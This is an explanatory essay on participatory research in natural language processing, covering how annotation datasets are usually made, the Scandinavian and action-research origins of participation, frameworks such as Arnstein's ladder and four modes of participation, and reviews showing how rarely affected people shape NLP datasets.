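# Participatory research in natural language processing, and why it is rarely used to build datasets

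## What is participatory research, and how are NLP datasets usually made?

In participatory research, people affected by the subject help decide what to study and how to study it, rather than only supplying data. The practice grew out of adult education, the social sciences and the Scandinavian trade unions, and is well established in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them. Affected people are all those whose lives a system influences, including those who do not use it, such as a patient whose doctor takes notes with a program. Much of the literature calls affected people stakeholders.

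Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that develops programs to work with human language, for example by translating, answering questions or flagging abusive messages. These programs learn from examples, and researchers test them on further examples, so the field depends on datasets, which are collections of text, often with labels. Attaching the labels is called annotation, and the people who do it are annotators. The trained programs are called models, and researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a scoring rule. The people who choose a dataset's contents and define its labels therefore partly decide what a model learns and what counts as a good result.

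### How a dataset usually comes about

Suppose a university team wants a program that spots abusive posts aimed at disabled people on a social media site. The team plans a dataset of 10,000 posts, each labeled "abusive" or "not abusive".

The team begins by choosing the task. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend a planning phase in which dataset makers set a goal, a budget and a level of quality, and make a first choice of texts and annotators. At this stage the team, perhaps with its funder, decides that the problem is detection and that a yes-or-no label captures it. Disabled users of the site might have preferred something else, such as a tool that gathers evidence for complaints, but the usual procedure gives them no chance to say so.

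The team next downloads posts from the site. Its search terms affect which posts it finds. For example, a search for slurs will miss most of the insulting posts that don't contain one. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the people who wrote such texts data subjects, and note that many of them have not consented to the use of their words and do not know about it. Some dataset makers take their labels from an automatic source instead of asking people to annotate the text. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, and 277 of these reported no human annotation.

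When people do the labelling, the team writes annotation guidelines, which tell annotators which labels exist and when each applies. *Overview of Annotation Creation* (2016) treats guidelines as one part of an annotation scheme, alongside a linguistic theory, a model of the phenomenon and a data format. Guidelines for labelling abuse therefore depend on a view of what abuse is, such as whether it includes a slur that a disabled person uses about herself, or a stranger's pity. The team decides such questions, though annotators can have some influence because they come across posts that the rules do not fit. Klie and colleagues advise annotating a small batch, checking the result, revising the guidelines and repeating the process. Of the 298 papers in their sample in which people labelled or wrote text, 68 reported such a process, and only 18 reported that annotators gave feedback on the task.

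The team also picks the annotators. They may be students, domain experts, the researchers themselves or crowdworkers, who earn a small fee per task on an online platform and usually have no say in the task. In about a quarter of the papers that Klie and colleagues studied, only workers with a good record on earlier jobs could take part. This is a reasonable check on diligence, but the team still doesn't know whether a worker has ever been targeted by posts like the ones being labelled.

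Papers often omit details of how their datasets were annotated. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported the source of the annotators for 90.4% of tasks, their expertise for 86.5%, their language proficiency for 24.0%, and training for 18.7%. They released usable guidelines for 34.1%. The researchers stress that a step missing from a paper may still have taken place. None of their 26 categories, which range from pay to political orientation, covers whether annotators could change the task, so a paper could report all 26 without addressing that.

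Studies of annotation work suggest that annotators can rarely change the label schemes they are given. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) reports that those who commission crowdwork supply both the data and the label scheme, and judge whether the work is good enough before they pay for it. On some platforms, they may keep work they have rejected. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of companies that annotate images, found that briefings, guidelines and quality control all served clients' demands, and that workers came to take the imposed categories for granted. Text annotation can have the same chain of command, from client to manager to annotator.

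Several annotators normally label each post, and the team has to turn their answers into one. It first measures how far they agree. A common measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each marks 10% of posts as abusive and they agree on 90% of all posts. Then p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The team usually treats a low value as a fault and fixes it by clarifying the rules, retraining the annotators or dropping items. In the sample of Klie and colleagues, 29 papers filtered their data by agreement.

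The remaining disagreements go to adjudication. Among the papers where this step applied, 34% reported using a majority vote and 46% did not make their method clear. If three of five annotators find a post harmless and the other two, the only disabled annotators, find it abusive, a majority vote labels the post "not abusive". The team also decides whether to instead keep the full distribution of answers, known as soft labels.

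Finally, the team releases the dataset and sets part of it aside for testing. If models are scored on accuracy, the score is the share of test posts to which a model gives the merged label. A model that gave the label chosen by the two disabled annotators would be marked wrong, and other laboratories that adopted the benchmark would be using that judgement without having discussed it.

### Origins in the workplace and in social research

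Scandinavian trade unions faced a comparable division of roles half a century ago, when employers brought in computer systems that other people had designed. From 1971 to 1973, according to the German design foundation Bauhaus Dessau, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and his colleague Olav Terje Bergo worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union on planning, control and data processing as employees experienced them. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), a history of the movement, describes the project's successors, including DEMOS in Sweden and DUE in Denmark. These projects gave unions knowledge they could use in dealing with employers. Unions also learned that the machines on the market often left too little room for what they wanted from work, so bargaining over the use of a finished system came too late.

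The UTOPIA project (1981–86) was based on the conclusion that workers should help develop the technology themselves. It brought computer scientists together with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, whose members laid out newspaper pages and feared for their trade. The political setting was unusually favourable. Sweden's 1976 Codetermination Act gave employees a right to take part in company decisions, and in the same year the Swedish parliament decided to found a research centre for working life, funded by a wage tax on employers. Lundin thinks the project would probably not have happened without this state support.

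In *Co-operative Design*, a 2000 conference paper, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall that the workers did not yet have the equipment under discussion, so the researchers built a laboratory with wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and sequences of slides that imitated a screen. The graphic workers laid out pages on these mock-ups and could then say in concrete terms what they needed. The researchers and workers learned each other's trades in the process. The project published requirements that unions used in local negotiations, and it studied a pilot system at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*.

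UTOPIA was less successful politically. Its researchers had hoped for a new Scandinavian model of technological development, but they later said that a lack of cooperation between unions ended that hope. The project's methods spread much more widely. By 2000, according to Bødker and colleagues, most developers at least claimed to support involving users early. Bødker and colleagues also admitted that they themselves had become "more of designers than of politicians". They said that researchers in their tradition had to keep asking both how to design systems that fit people and how to enable people to design their own.

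Participatory action research, which comes from the social sciences, takes a similar position. Participatory Methods' *Participatory Action Research* traces it to Kurt Lewin in the 1940s, to the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, and to Orlando Fals Borda in Colombia, who believed that academics should work alongside marginalised communities to bring about change. A group repeats a cycle of reflection, analysis and action. Cornish, Breton and Moreno-Tabarez (2023), in *Participatory Action Research*, define it as research that the people who live with a problem take part in and lead. The two traditions overlapped in Sweden, where the statutes of the working-life centre prescribed action research.

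A dataset of abusive posts has elements of both participatory design, which concerns tools, and participatory action research, which concerns inquiry. Developers use the dataset to build filters, and it also records a finding about what abuse is.

### What surveys, interviews and workshops yield

HCI researchers have a stock of methods for learning from people, and each brings in a different kind of material.

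In a survey, many people answer the same questions, so researchers can count and compare the answers. The weakness is that respondents mostly choose among options somebody else thought of. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) report that critics call a design process "pseudo-participation" if people only select or rate ready-made choices.

Interviews are slower and reach fewer people, but they reveal people's reasons and sometimes show that the researchers were working on the wrong problem. Ziems and colleagues give the example of GPTCoach, a chatbot that encourages physical activity. The obvious plan was for it to give good personal advice. In interviews, health experts explained that they avoid unsolicited advice and help clients find their own goals, so the developers changed both the design and how they evaluated it.

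In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among a handful of participants. The researcher learns what they think about a topic and where they disagree, and the participants may change their minds as they hear one another. In a co-design workshop, participants also make something, such as a paper prototype or a draft list of labels. *Participatory Design for Positive Impact* (Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scottish project against online gender-based violence in which staff of non-governmental organisations worked through exercises to develop categories of abuse.

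People in a group may go along with the first opinion they hear. The Delphi method tries to avoid this by having a panel answer a questionnaire anonymously, without meeting. The organisers use the answers to prepare the next round, and the rounds continue until the panel has worked out a joint position that reflects its members' views.

Using one of these methods does not in itself make research participatory. Ziems and colleagues describe participatory research as an orientation towards involving people in making knowledge, which many methods can serve. Whether people had a say depends on what they could decide. In *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing*, Caselli, Cibin and colleagues (2021) count it as participation-washing when a company holds workshops but ignores the results.

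### Four modes of participation

Delgado and colleagues compared nine traditions, from user-centred design to theories of democracy, and developed a framework of four questions and four modes of participation. The modes are ordered by how much power participants hold, from least to most. Wilson and colleagues, who later tried the framework on three of their own projects, describe it roughly as follows.

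| Question | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | To improve the user's experience | To bring the system closer to people's preferences and values | To deliberate about its features | To shape its scope and purpose |
| What is on the table? | The user interface | The underlying data, including annotation | The overall design, including the task | Whether to build the system, and why |
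| Who is involved? | People the team recruits for single pieces of feedback | People the team recruits for their expertise | People the community chooses to work on the design | People the community chooses, with a central role throughout |
| What form does it take? | Questionnaires and interviews | Group discussions with the team | Continuing joint prototyping and decisions | Participants decide how participation itself will work |

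Delgado and colleagues mean this as a description and do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. A project can also fall in different columns for different questions.

For the invented dataset, consultation might begin after the team has already fixed its two labels. The team sends a questionnaire to 200 disabled users of the site to find out which of eight kinds of post they find most hurtful and whether a planned reporting screen is clear. It reads the replies, adds some examples to the guidelines and carries on, without ever telling the respondents what it did with their answers.

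To include people, the team would recruit a dozen disabled users for their knowledge and go through the draft guidelines with them. Suppose they object that the worst messages they receive contain no insults, only advice about miracle cures or remarks that the writer would rather be dead than live like them. The team agrees and adds a third label. It could also have refused, because it still decides what the guidelines say and whom to invite.

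In a collaboration, the community chooses who takes part. For example, an association of disabled people names its own representatives, who work with the researchers for a year. Together they draft labels, try them on a few hundred posts, debate the results and revise the labels. They also decide jointly how to treat disagreement between annotators, and perhaps keep every annotator's answer instead of a majority vote. The task may change too, because the representatives might want a filter that hides abusive posts from the recipient but saves them as evidence, which would require a label for threats.

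If the association owns the project, it first decides whether to build a dataset at all. It may conclude that collecting the most cruel posts about its members would do more harm than good, and decide against it. If it goes ahead, it sets the purpose, decides how members take part and brings in the researchers for their technical skill. It also sets the rules on who may hold, use, share, change or withdraw the dataset, which are known as data governance.

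Disabled people could label posts in any of these versions, or as crowdworkers under the original plan, so their presence among the annotators is not enough to tell which mode a project used.

The projects of Wilson and colleagues show that real cases can be hard to classify. In one, staff of the Scottish careers service took part in a Delphi study to define the task of a chatbot for young people. The study's form, a series of questionnaires, resembles consultation, but the researchers left it unclassified. They rated the study's goal as ownership because the panel decided what the chatbot was for, a power that the young people who would use it did not have.

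In another project, speakers of Scottish Gaelic held text conversations about museum exhibits, and developers could later train a chatbot on these conversations. The researchers largely ran the procedure themselves, though a Gaelic specialist on the team helped to shape the task. The researchers rated the project "include" on the question of what was "on the table", because the speakers provided the underlying data. This rating shows that the framework is ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for datasets, since data can be "on the table" either because people hand it over or because they decide what happens to it, and people have a say only if they decide.

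## Why should people affected by a technology help design and evaluate it?

Delgado and colleagues distinguish between instrumental and normative reasons for giving people a say over data. The instrumental reason is that participation produces a better result, and the normative reason is that including the people who will live with a system is right in itself. Many projects appeal to both, but they can lead to different decisions.

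### Affected people know things that researchers do not

Applied to datasets, the instrumental argument runs as follows:

1. A dataset is useful only if its texts and labels fit the problem that its makers want to solve.
2. People who live with the problem know things about it that researchers do not.
3. Researchers will not learn these things unless those people help choose the texts and labels.
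4. Those people should therefore help choose them.

Labels should fit the problem, but experts can misread a problem they have studied. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) examined American anti-poverty and urban renewal programs. In Denver, planners saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and mistakenly concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

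Text can be misread in the same way. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) cites a project that hired young people formerly involved with gangs to interpret Twitter posts from that setting, because outsiders could easily misunderstand the posts.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists. Most of them did not know what else was available, and assumed that a modest request was most likely to succeed. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A questionnaire about eight kinds of abusive post could mislead a dataset team in the same way.

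The instrumental argument's weakest premise is that researchers can learn these things only by sharing decisions. The Denver planners learned about credit through consultation, and a dataset team could learn a great deal by conducting interviews or hiring a disabled researcher. The argument therefore justifies participation only to the extent that it improves the data. It also leaves open who decides what counts as an improvement. Delgado and colleagues note that a "better" outcome may be one that suits people's needs, or one that brings the designers more profit or legitimacy.

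### People who bear the consequences are owed a say

The normative argument does not depend on what participants know:

1. People should be able to influence decisions that affect their interests.
2. Decisions about a dataset affect the interests of people who will live with the systems built on it.
3. Those people should therefore be able to influence decisions about the dataset.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace it to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, under which what touches all alike needs the approval of all. Its modern form owes much to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments in 1970. Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include, but he saw its odd consequences. People who pay more tax might claim more votes, and Latin Americans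 might claim a vote in United States elections.

The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted consequences of this kind in an influential 2007 article and restated the argument in *Democratically Binding* (2011). He rejects the view that democracy is a way for an existing group to govern itself and that who belongs to the group is not a democratic question. On that view, a country where one adult in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than one where all could, and campaigners for women's suffrage could not have appealed to democracy, which Goodin considers absurd. His point also applies to a dataset team that settles its labels by a fair vote among its own members, since the vote is not evidence that the right people took part.

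Goodin would include everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect. A narrower rule would be circular, because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who takes part. He concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything. He argues that including unaffected people does no harm, because they would vote at random and not change the outcome. This may be true of an election, but in a workshop with twelve seats, each unaffected person takes the place of someone who is affected.

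Mark Warren proposes a narrower principle in *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle*, under which people should be included in decisions that affect their essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Disabled users would have a claim to inclusion if a filter repeatedly silenced them, but a filter that delayed everyone's posts by a second would give no one such a claim. This makes it easier to decide whom to include, though people can still disagree about which interests are essential.

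*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes a more basic objection, that appeals to the principle leave unclear what is wrong with merely being affected. A café may lose customers to a new rival, for example, without gaining any right to vote on the rival's menu. Defenders of participation in dataset-making therefore need to say more than that a dataset affects people. They could use a version of the principle that Fung and Gray attribute to Gray, in which influence should follow power and protect people from domination. If researchers define abuse on behalf of people who can neither contest the definition nor easily avoid the filters that use it, those people have a stronger claim to influence than the café owner.

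Scholars also disagree about whether the principle applies outside government. Dahl and Goodin apply it to governments, which, unlike university laboratories, can coerce people. Most other contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce extend it to companies, charities and other bodies. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly claims that everyone affected by AI is entitled to help shape and govern it.

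Even if people are owed influence, it need not come through equal votes. Fung and Gray mention speaking rights, trade unions and a duty on decision makers to review how their choices affect others. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each vote by how strongly the decision affects the voter, or giving everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. Under the second scheme, a deaf participant could save most of her votes for the guidelines on insults about sign language.

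### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein defined citizen participation as citizen power, and ranked its forms on a ladder of eight rungs by how far people could determine the result. The last column below applies each rung to the hypothetical dataset of abusive posts.

| Rung | What happens | In the abuse dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on committees to win their support | The team advertises an advisory board that never sees the labels |
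| 2. Therapy | Officials try to cure people instead of changing their conditions | The team coaches disabled users to take abuse less personally |
| 3. Informing | Officials announce plans and offer no way to respond | The team publishes its finished guidelines |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and remain free to ignore them | The team sends out a questionnaire |
| 5. Placation | People advise and officials decide | A few hand-picked users comment on the labels |
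| 6. Partnership | People negotiate with officials | Users and researchers must agree on each label |
| 7. Delegated power | People hold most of the seats | Disabled users have a majority on the committee that sets the labels |
| 8. Citizen control | People manage the program | An association runs the project and hires the researchers |

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Her examples show that a process can involve many people and still be on a low rung. At a meeting in New Haven, officials told 300 residents that by attending they were participating in planning, then asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which hardly anyone would oppose.

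She admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that real programs might need 150 rungs. She also warned that officials could hire poor people at any rung, whether for their skills or to keep them quiet.

### Where the two arguments part

The Denver consultation would satisfy the instrumental argument, because the planners learned what they needed to know. It would not satisfy the normative argument if the planners could have ignored what they learned.

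The arguments also lead to different choices of participants. A team that only wants the best labels might recruit moderators of disability forums, who have seen thousands of abusive posts, and stop when new interviews no longer change the guidelines. A team that believes it owes people a say would let disabled users choose their own representatives. It would keep them involved even if they told the researchers nothing new, and accept some decisions that made the filter less accurate.

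In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, according to Birhane and colleagues. *Language Technologies as if People Mattered* (Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai, 2024) reports that Te Hiku, the Māori media company behind the collection, refused to sell or license it to developers from outside the community. Someone who cared only about accurate speech recognition would have wanted as many developers as possible to have the recordings, but Te Hiku wanted Māori people to control and benefit from whatever was built, and trained its own system.

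Birhane and colleagues distinguish participatory projects by their aims. Some use participation to improve an algorithm's performance, for example through better labels, and some to improve the design process. A third kind, called collective exploration, organizes the whole project around a community's needs. Only this kind lets participants discard the project itself. Birhane and colleagues say it is rare in AI because it takes time and fits poorly with the field's emphasis on efficiency, novelty and record scores.

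### Participation as work, consultation and justice

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that developers cannot repair machine learning by adding participation to it. They also argue that many people already participate, but under poor terms.

Participation as work covers everything people contribute to these systems, often without knowing it. Photographers and crowdworkers helped produce ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images. Language researchers have used Wikipedia's text for over a decade. Web users label images when they solve picture puzzles to prove they are human. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask such people for consent, let them opt out and offer them compensation.

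In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views in short, separate episodes. Sloane and colleagues accept that this may be the most a project can manage, but they want each consultation to fit its setting. Otherwise, consultation can become a performance, as when a city requires a workshop before granting a building permit, but experts ignore what residents say.

Participation as justice is a long partnership in which designers work with people to address the structural causes of harm. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this well, because their business depends on scale, which means spreading a product to new settings without a matching rise in cost. Datasets are tied to the setting they came from, and so are agreements with participants. If British wheelchair users helped define abuse for one website, their work would not establish what deaf users in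 Brazil find abusive, so a developer expanding there would have to pay for participation again.

Birhane and colleagues disagree with part of this account. They hold that people participate only if they know they are participating, and they warn against confusing participation with labor. The disagreement is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. Calling crowdwork "participation" draws attention to what developers owe crowdworkers, but it also lets a company advertise ordinary labelling as participatory. Researchers can accept the demand for consent and pay and still reserve "participatory" for projects in which people have a say.

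### Who counts as affected, and who speaks for them?

*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) lists five groups to involve in language research: the researchers, the people who produced the data, the institutions that provide access to it, the people it represents and the people who use it. Researchers should work with representatives of all five and begin from the perspective of those with the least power. If they cannot, they should write a "data biography", which records who owns the data, who collected it, and why, when and how they did so.

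A list of affected people can still miss some of them. For example, someone whose harmless post a filter deletes may never have used the dataset or appeared in it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) notes that work on participatory AI often pays more attention to how people take part than to who they are, and argues for considering people who are only indirectly connected to a system.

Some affected people, such as young children, cannot easily take part. Goodin suggests guardians for people who cannot vote, but a guardian must know the person's interests and be willing to act on them, even against the guardian's own. AI projects are often less careful. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing children, actors playing patients, and a developer who recruited colleagues from the same company to represent outside groups. A teacher may know a child well, but an employee who speaks for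 the public has a reason not to raise problems with the product.

Participants may disagree. Some disabled people find a post about their "inspiring" courage insulting, while others are pleased by it. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) warns that powerful members may define a group in ways that other members do not recognize, and then pressure them to conform. Birhane and colleagues add that the people who do not take part are usually the worst-off, such as those who cannot read well or have no free time.

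Elections help somewhat, because members can replace a representative who ignores them. The team can also publish the disagreement, reporting, for example, that eight of twelve participants called a post abusive and four did not, instead of announcing what "the disabled community" thinks. Even then, as *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* argues, participation cannot turn a contested social category into something that can be measured neutrally. Caselli and colleagues add that a community may take shape only during a project, in which case there is no fixed population to sample beforehand. These are good reasons to claim less for twelve participants, but not to prefer a team with no disabled members, which is even less representative.

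### Does lay input lower technical quality?

Some developers worry that participation makes systems worse. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had worked on participatory AI projects. One thought that participants were bad at working out what they value, and another thought that participants had no idea how the technology worked. Delgado and colleagues reported these opinions but did not test whether participation made any system worse.

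Whether participants need technical knowledge depends on the decision. A disabled user does not need to understand a classifier to explain why a stranger's pity hurts. Other choices have technical consequences. If 1,000 of the 10,000 posts are abusive and participants want to label ten kinds of abuse, each label will have 100 examples on average, and a model may not learn the rarer ones. Participants need to know this before they choose, and another interviewee said that developers must explain such consequences before people can discuss them.

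Explanations can also silence people. Arnstein reports that in Providence, Rhode Island, Black representatives objected to a plan that put four playgrounds in the white half of a neighborhood and two in the Black half. An official responded with a long technical explanation of land costs, which most residents did not seem to follow, and the meeting approved the plan although fairer options existed. Caselli and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that a community knows nothing about technology, since people already use their experience with many technologies to understand new ones.

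A lower score doesn't always mean lower quality. If participants add a label for pity, models will probably score worse because the task is harder, but they may still be more useful to the people who receive the posts. Open participation is also compatible with technical work. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, an online community for African language technology with over 400 participants and no entry requirements, which produced 46 translation benchmarks. This example doesn't show that openness made the benchmarks better.

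### Can participation make a bad system look acceptable?

People in power can use participation to make their decisions look legitimate without giving up control. Birhane and colleagues recall that British colonial administrators in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement. Arnstein wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because it lets those in charge claim to have considered every side.

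Sloane and colleagues compare participation-washing, in which participants have no real influence, with international development projects that rest on manufactured consent. A team can mislead participants unintentionally. For example, it may listen carefully to their comments about labels after the only decision that mattered to them, whether to build the system, has been made.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a program that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The four-year process around the program included an external ethical review and two evaluations, and the county presented that process as a model of responsible practice. In the 22 official documents that the study examined, affected families appear only as people whose data the program uses. Doubts about whether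 the program should exist were excluded before participation began.

Participants seldom get to question whether a project should go ahead at all. None of the 80 participatory AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants rule out AI as a solution. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), official guidance does little to help because it rarely includes a mechanism that ties what a community says to changes in a system. The paper proposes a ledger that would record each contribution and its influence. This could expose a team that ignored its participants, but it could not make a harmful system worth building. In an example adapted from Birhane and colleagues, better labels for a system that targets refugees may simply help the system find them.

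### The right to refuse

People's agreement is poor evidence that they want a project if they cannot refuse it. Caselli and colleagues make this the eighth of their nine principles for language technology. They argue that researchers often assume a community wants their help, and must instead accept the risk that it will refuse and so prevent or halt the work. Their example is a fictional doctoral student who studies trade unions, where some members feel too exposed when describing their experiences. Birhane and colleagues go further and count collective refusal as a form of participation. They also ask whether people can refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities.

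To honor refusal, the team planning the abuse dataset would have to ask disabled users before collecting posts and before its funding depended on delivering them. Caselli and colleagues regard consent as authentic only if people understand what they are agreeing to, so the team would need to avoid jargon and compare the dataset with familiar things. It would also have to explain who might obtain the posts and how else the posts could be used. If an association refused, the team could not scrape its members' public posts instead. The team would need to decide in advance what to do if an association refused but some of its members wanted to go ahead.

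The team would have to solve the practical problems of withdrawal early. The team can delete a person's posts only if it knows which ones are hers, so it needs a record of contributors, which puts their privacy at risk. A separate organization could hold that record. The team should pay people for the work they have done even if they leave. If the dataset serves as a benchmark, deletions will change the test, so the team will have to number the versions to keep researchers from comparing scores across them.

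The team has much less control over the dataset after releasing it. It can remove posts from its own copy but not from copies that others have downloaded, and deleting a post does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it. An honest consent form would include these limits. The team could keep more control by hosting the dataset on its own servers and approving each user.

A community that controls its own recordings still cannot stop developers from finding its language elsewhere. Markl and colleagues report that OpenAI did not get consent from Māori people or meaningfully engage with them before training its speech recognition model Whisper on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech, which probably came from the web rather than from Te Hiku's recordings.

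## How far apart are HCI and NLP in practice?

Researchers who argue for participation in NLP usually start by saying that the field has very little of it. *DOSA* (2024), which introduces a dataset about objects with social meaning in different parts of India, notes that HCI has made extensive use of surveys, focus groups and interviews, while participatory methods are "largely lacking" in NLP. *DOSA* counts surveys and games as participatory methods, so its claim is that NLP researchers seldom use any organised way of learning from the people a system will affect. If that is true, they must share decisions with those people even more rarely.

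For support, *DOSA* cites *The Six Conundrums of Building and Deploying Language Technologies for Social Good*, which Diddee, Bali, Choudhury and Mukhija presented in 2022 at ACM COMPASS, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on computing and sustainable societies. A year earlier, Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali had made a similar claim in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021), writing that most language technology for social good had come about with "little or no engagement with the end-user communities". By their account, researchers mostly relied on their own expertise or on ad hoc surveys to decide which technologies to build. Even the critics who wanted more involvement had not described a systematic way to organise it.

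Mukhija and colleagues criticised methods and did not survey the literature. For their statement about engagement, they cited earlier work, including the guiding principles of Caselli and colleagues, who made a modest count of papers.

### A search for "community"

The ACL Anthology is the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP. It holds papers from the society's own conferences and many related ones. On 30 April 2021, Caselli and colleagues searched it for the word "community" and inspected the 100 papers that came up. Nine described some engagement with a community of speakers. All nine concerned endangered languages and offered technical help with tasks such as archiving and documentation. Speakers did not take an active and direct part in designing the tool in any of the nine.

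We cannot conclude from these results that 9% of NLP papers engage with communities. A hundred is a suspiciously round number and a small one for this archive, so the search tool may have shown only its top results. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a collection of 76,229 papers from the Anthology, and far more than 100 of those must contain such a common search term. NLP authors also often write "the community" to mean their fellow researchers, which would fill the results with irrelevant papers.

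The search also missed at least one important project. Masakhane, the online community for African languages, reported its participatory translation work in a 2020 ACL publication that is not among the nine papers.

The count of zero is more informative than the count of nine because papers on endangered languages are among the most likely to show shared decisions. Researchers usually need the speakers' cooperation to get any data at all. Even in these papers, Caselli and colleagues found that speakers supplied language and researchers designed the tools.

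Communities do sometimes shape NLP datasets. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) analysed 150 papers from the Anthology and from speech-processing conferences to see how authors define and study languages with little data. One example it quotes is a 2022 paper on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language. The team behind that paper had 24 hours of recordings, but community members told them it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died. The researchers therefore used only one speaker's recordings, and the finished corpus came to 3.46 hours. This case doesn't show how often such shared decisions happen in NLP.

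### Counterspeech: a third of the papers use one family of datasets

Reviews of whole subfields avoid some of the problems of a keyword search because the reviewers gather and read the papers on a topic. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on counterspeech, the practice of answering hateful posts instead of removing them. Counterspeech is a promising place to look for participation because the first attempts to automate it took inspiration from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that were already doing it.

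In March 2025 the reviewers searched DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, with 11 keywords such as "counter-narratives". Two of them selected the relevant publications and a third checked their selection, leaving 74. They also held focus groups with five NGOs to compare the papers with what practitioners do.

Close to half of the 74 publications took their hate speech or replies from an existing dataset, and 66% of those, or roughly a third of all the publications, used a version of one called CONAN. NGO workers wrote the hateful messages and the replies in the original 2019 version. In later versions, programs generated much of the text and NGO workers corrected or rated it.

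In the reviewers' tables, NGO workers contributed to nine of the 74 publications, or 12%, and four of those nine are versions of CONAN. Much of what this subfield has learned from NGOs thus comes from a few projects whose data other researchers repeatedly reuse. A paper that reuses CONAN benefits from the NGO workers' knowledge, but the workers have no influence on its question or on how its authors judge the results. The workers' examples are also ageing, and the reviewers worry that newer models may have seen the exact replies in training, though they call this speculative.

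Dinkar and colleagues also classified the work by the four modes of participation. They placed six publications under "consult", another four, with a question mark, between "consult" and "include", and none under "collaborate" or "own". Even counting the four doubtful cases, that makes 10 of 74, or 14%.

Academics did much of the human work instead. In 26 publications (35%), the authors or other academics annotated or evaluated the counterspeech, and the tables list another 12 with no human input. Some papers use "expert" to mean an NGO worker, others a professional translator, and others someone who knows computer science or linguistics. A reader told only that experts checked the data therefore cannot tell whether any of them had dealt with hateful posts outside research.

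These figures depend on who counts as affected. In one of the reviewed projects, 94% of the crowdworkers had come across hate speech online and 70% had responded to it. The reviewers treated such people as bystanders and marked the papers that relied on them as "possibly" involving stakeholders. Counting these papers would raise the number in which affected people took part, but not the number in which they had a say in the research.

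About 43% of the publications did not mention which group the hate speech targeted, so their researchers are very unlikely to have invited members of that group to participate.

### Education: many papers mention teachers and few include them

In education, it is much easier to say who the research is for. In *Incentives Of EdTech*, Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reviewed 204 NLP papers on educational technology from 2024 and 2025, covering topics such as essay scoring, grammar correction and automated tutoring. Of these, 160 came from two specialist workshops and 44 from the main ACL conferences. Three of the researchers read the papers, spending about 45 minutes on each, and recorded which groups each paper mentioned, which it included in the research, and how.

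Teachers took part in the research for 26 of the 97 papers that mentioned them. That is 27% of those papers, but only 13% of the whole sample. Learners took part in 38 of the 170 papers that mentioned them, and those 38 make up 19% of the whole sample. Only two papers mentioned parents.

The reviewers then graded how much each group had contributed. A "high" grade meant that its members were integral to designing and completing the research, "middling" that they annotated or evaluated data without any input on the design, and "low" that they were only test subjects. When teachers took part, their contribution was middling in 65.5% of cases. Even if it were high in all the other cases, teachers would have helped to design the research in only about 5% of the papers in the sample. Learners were mostly test subjects.

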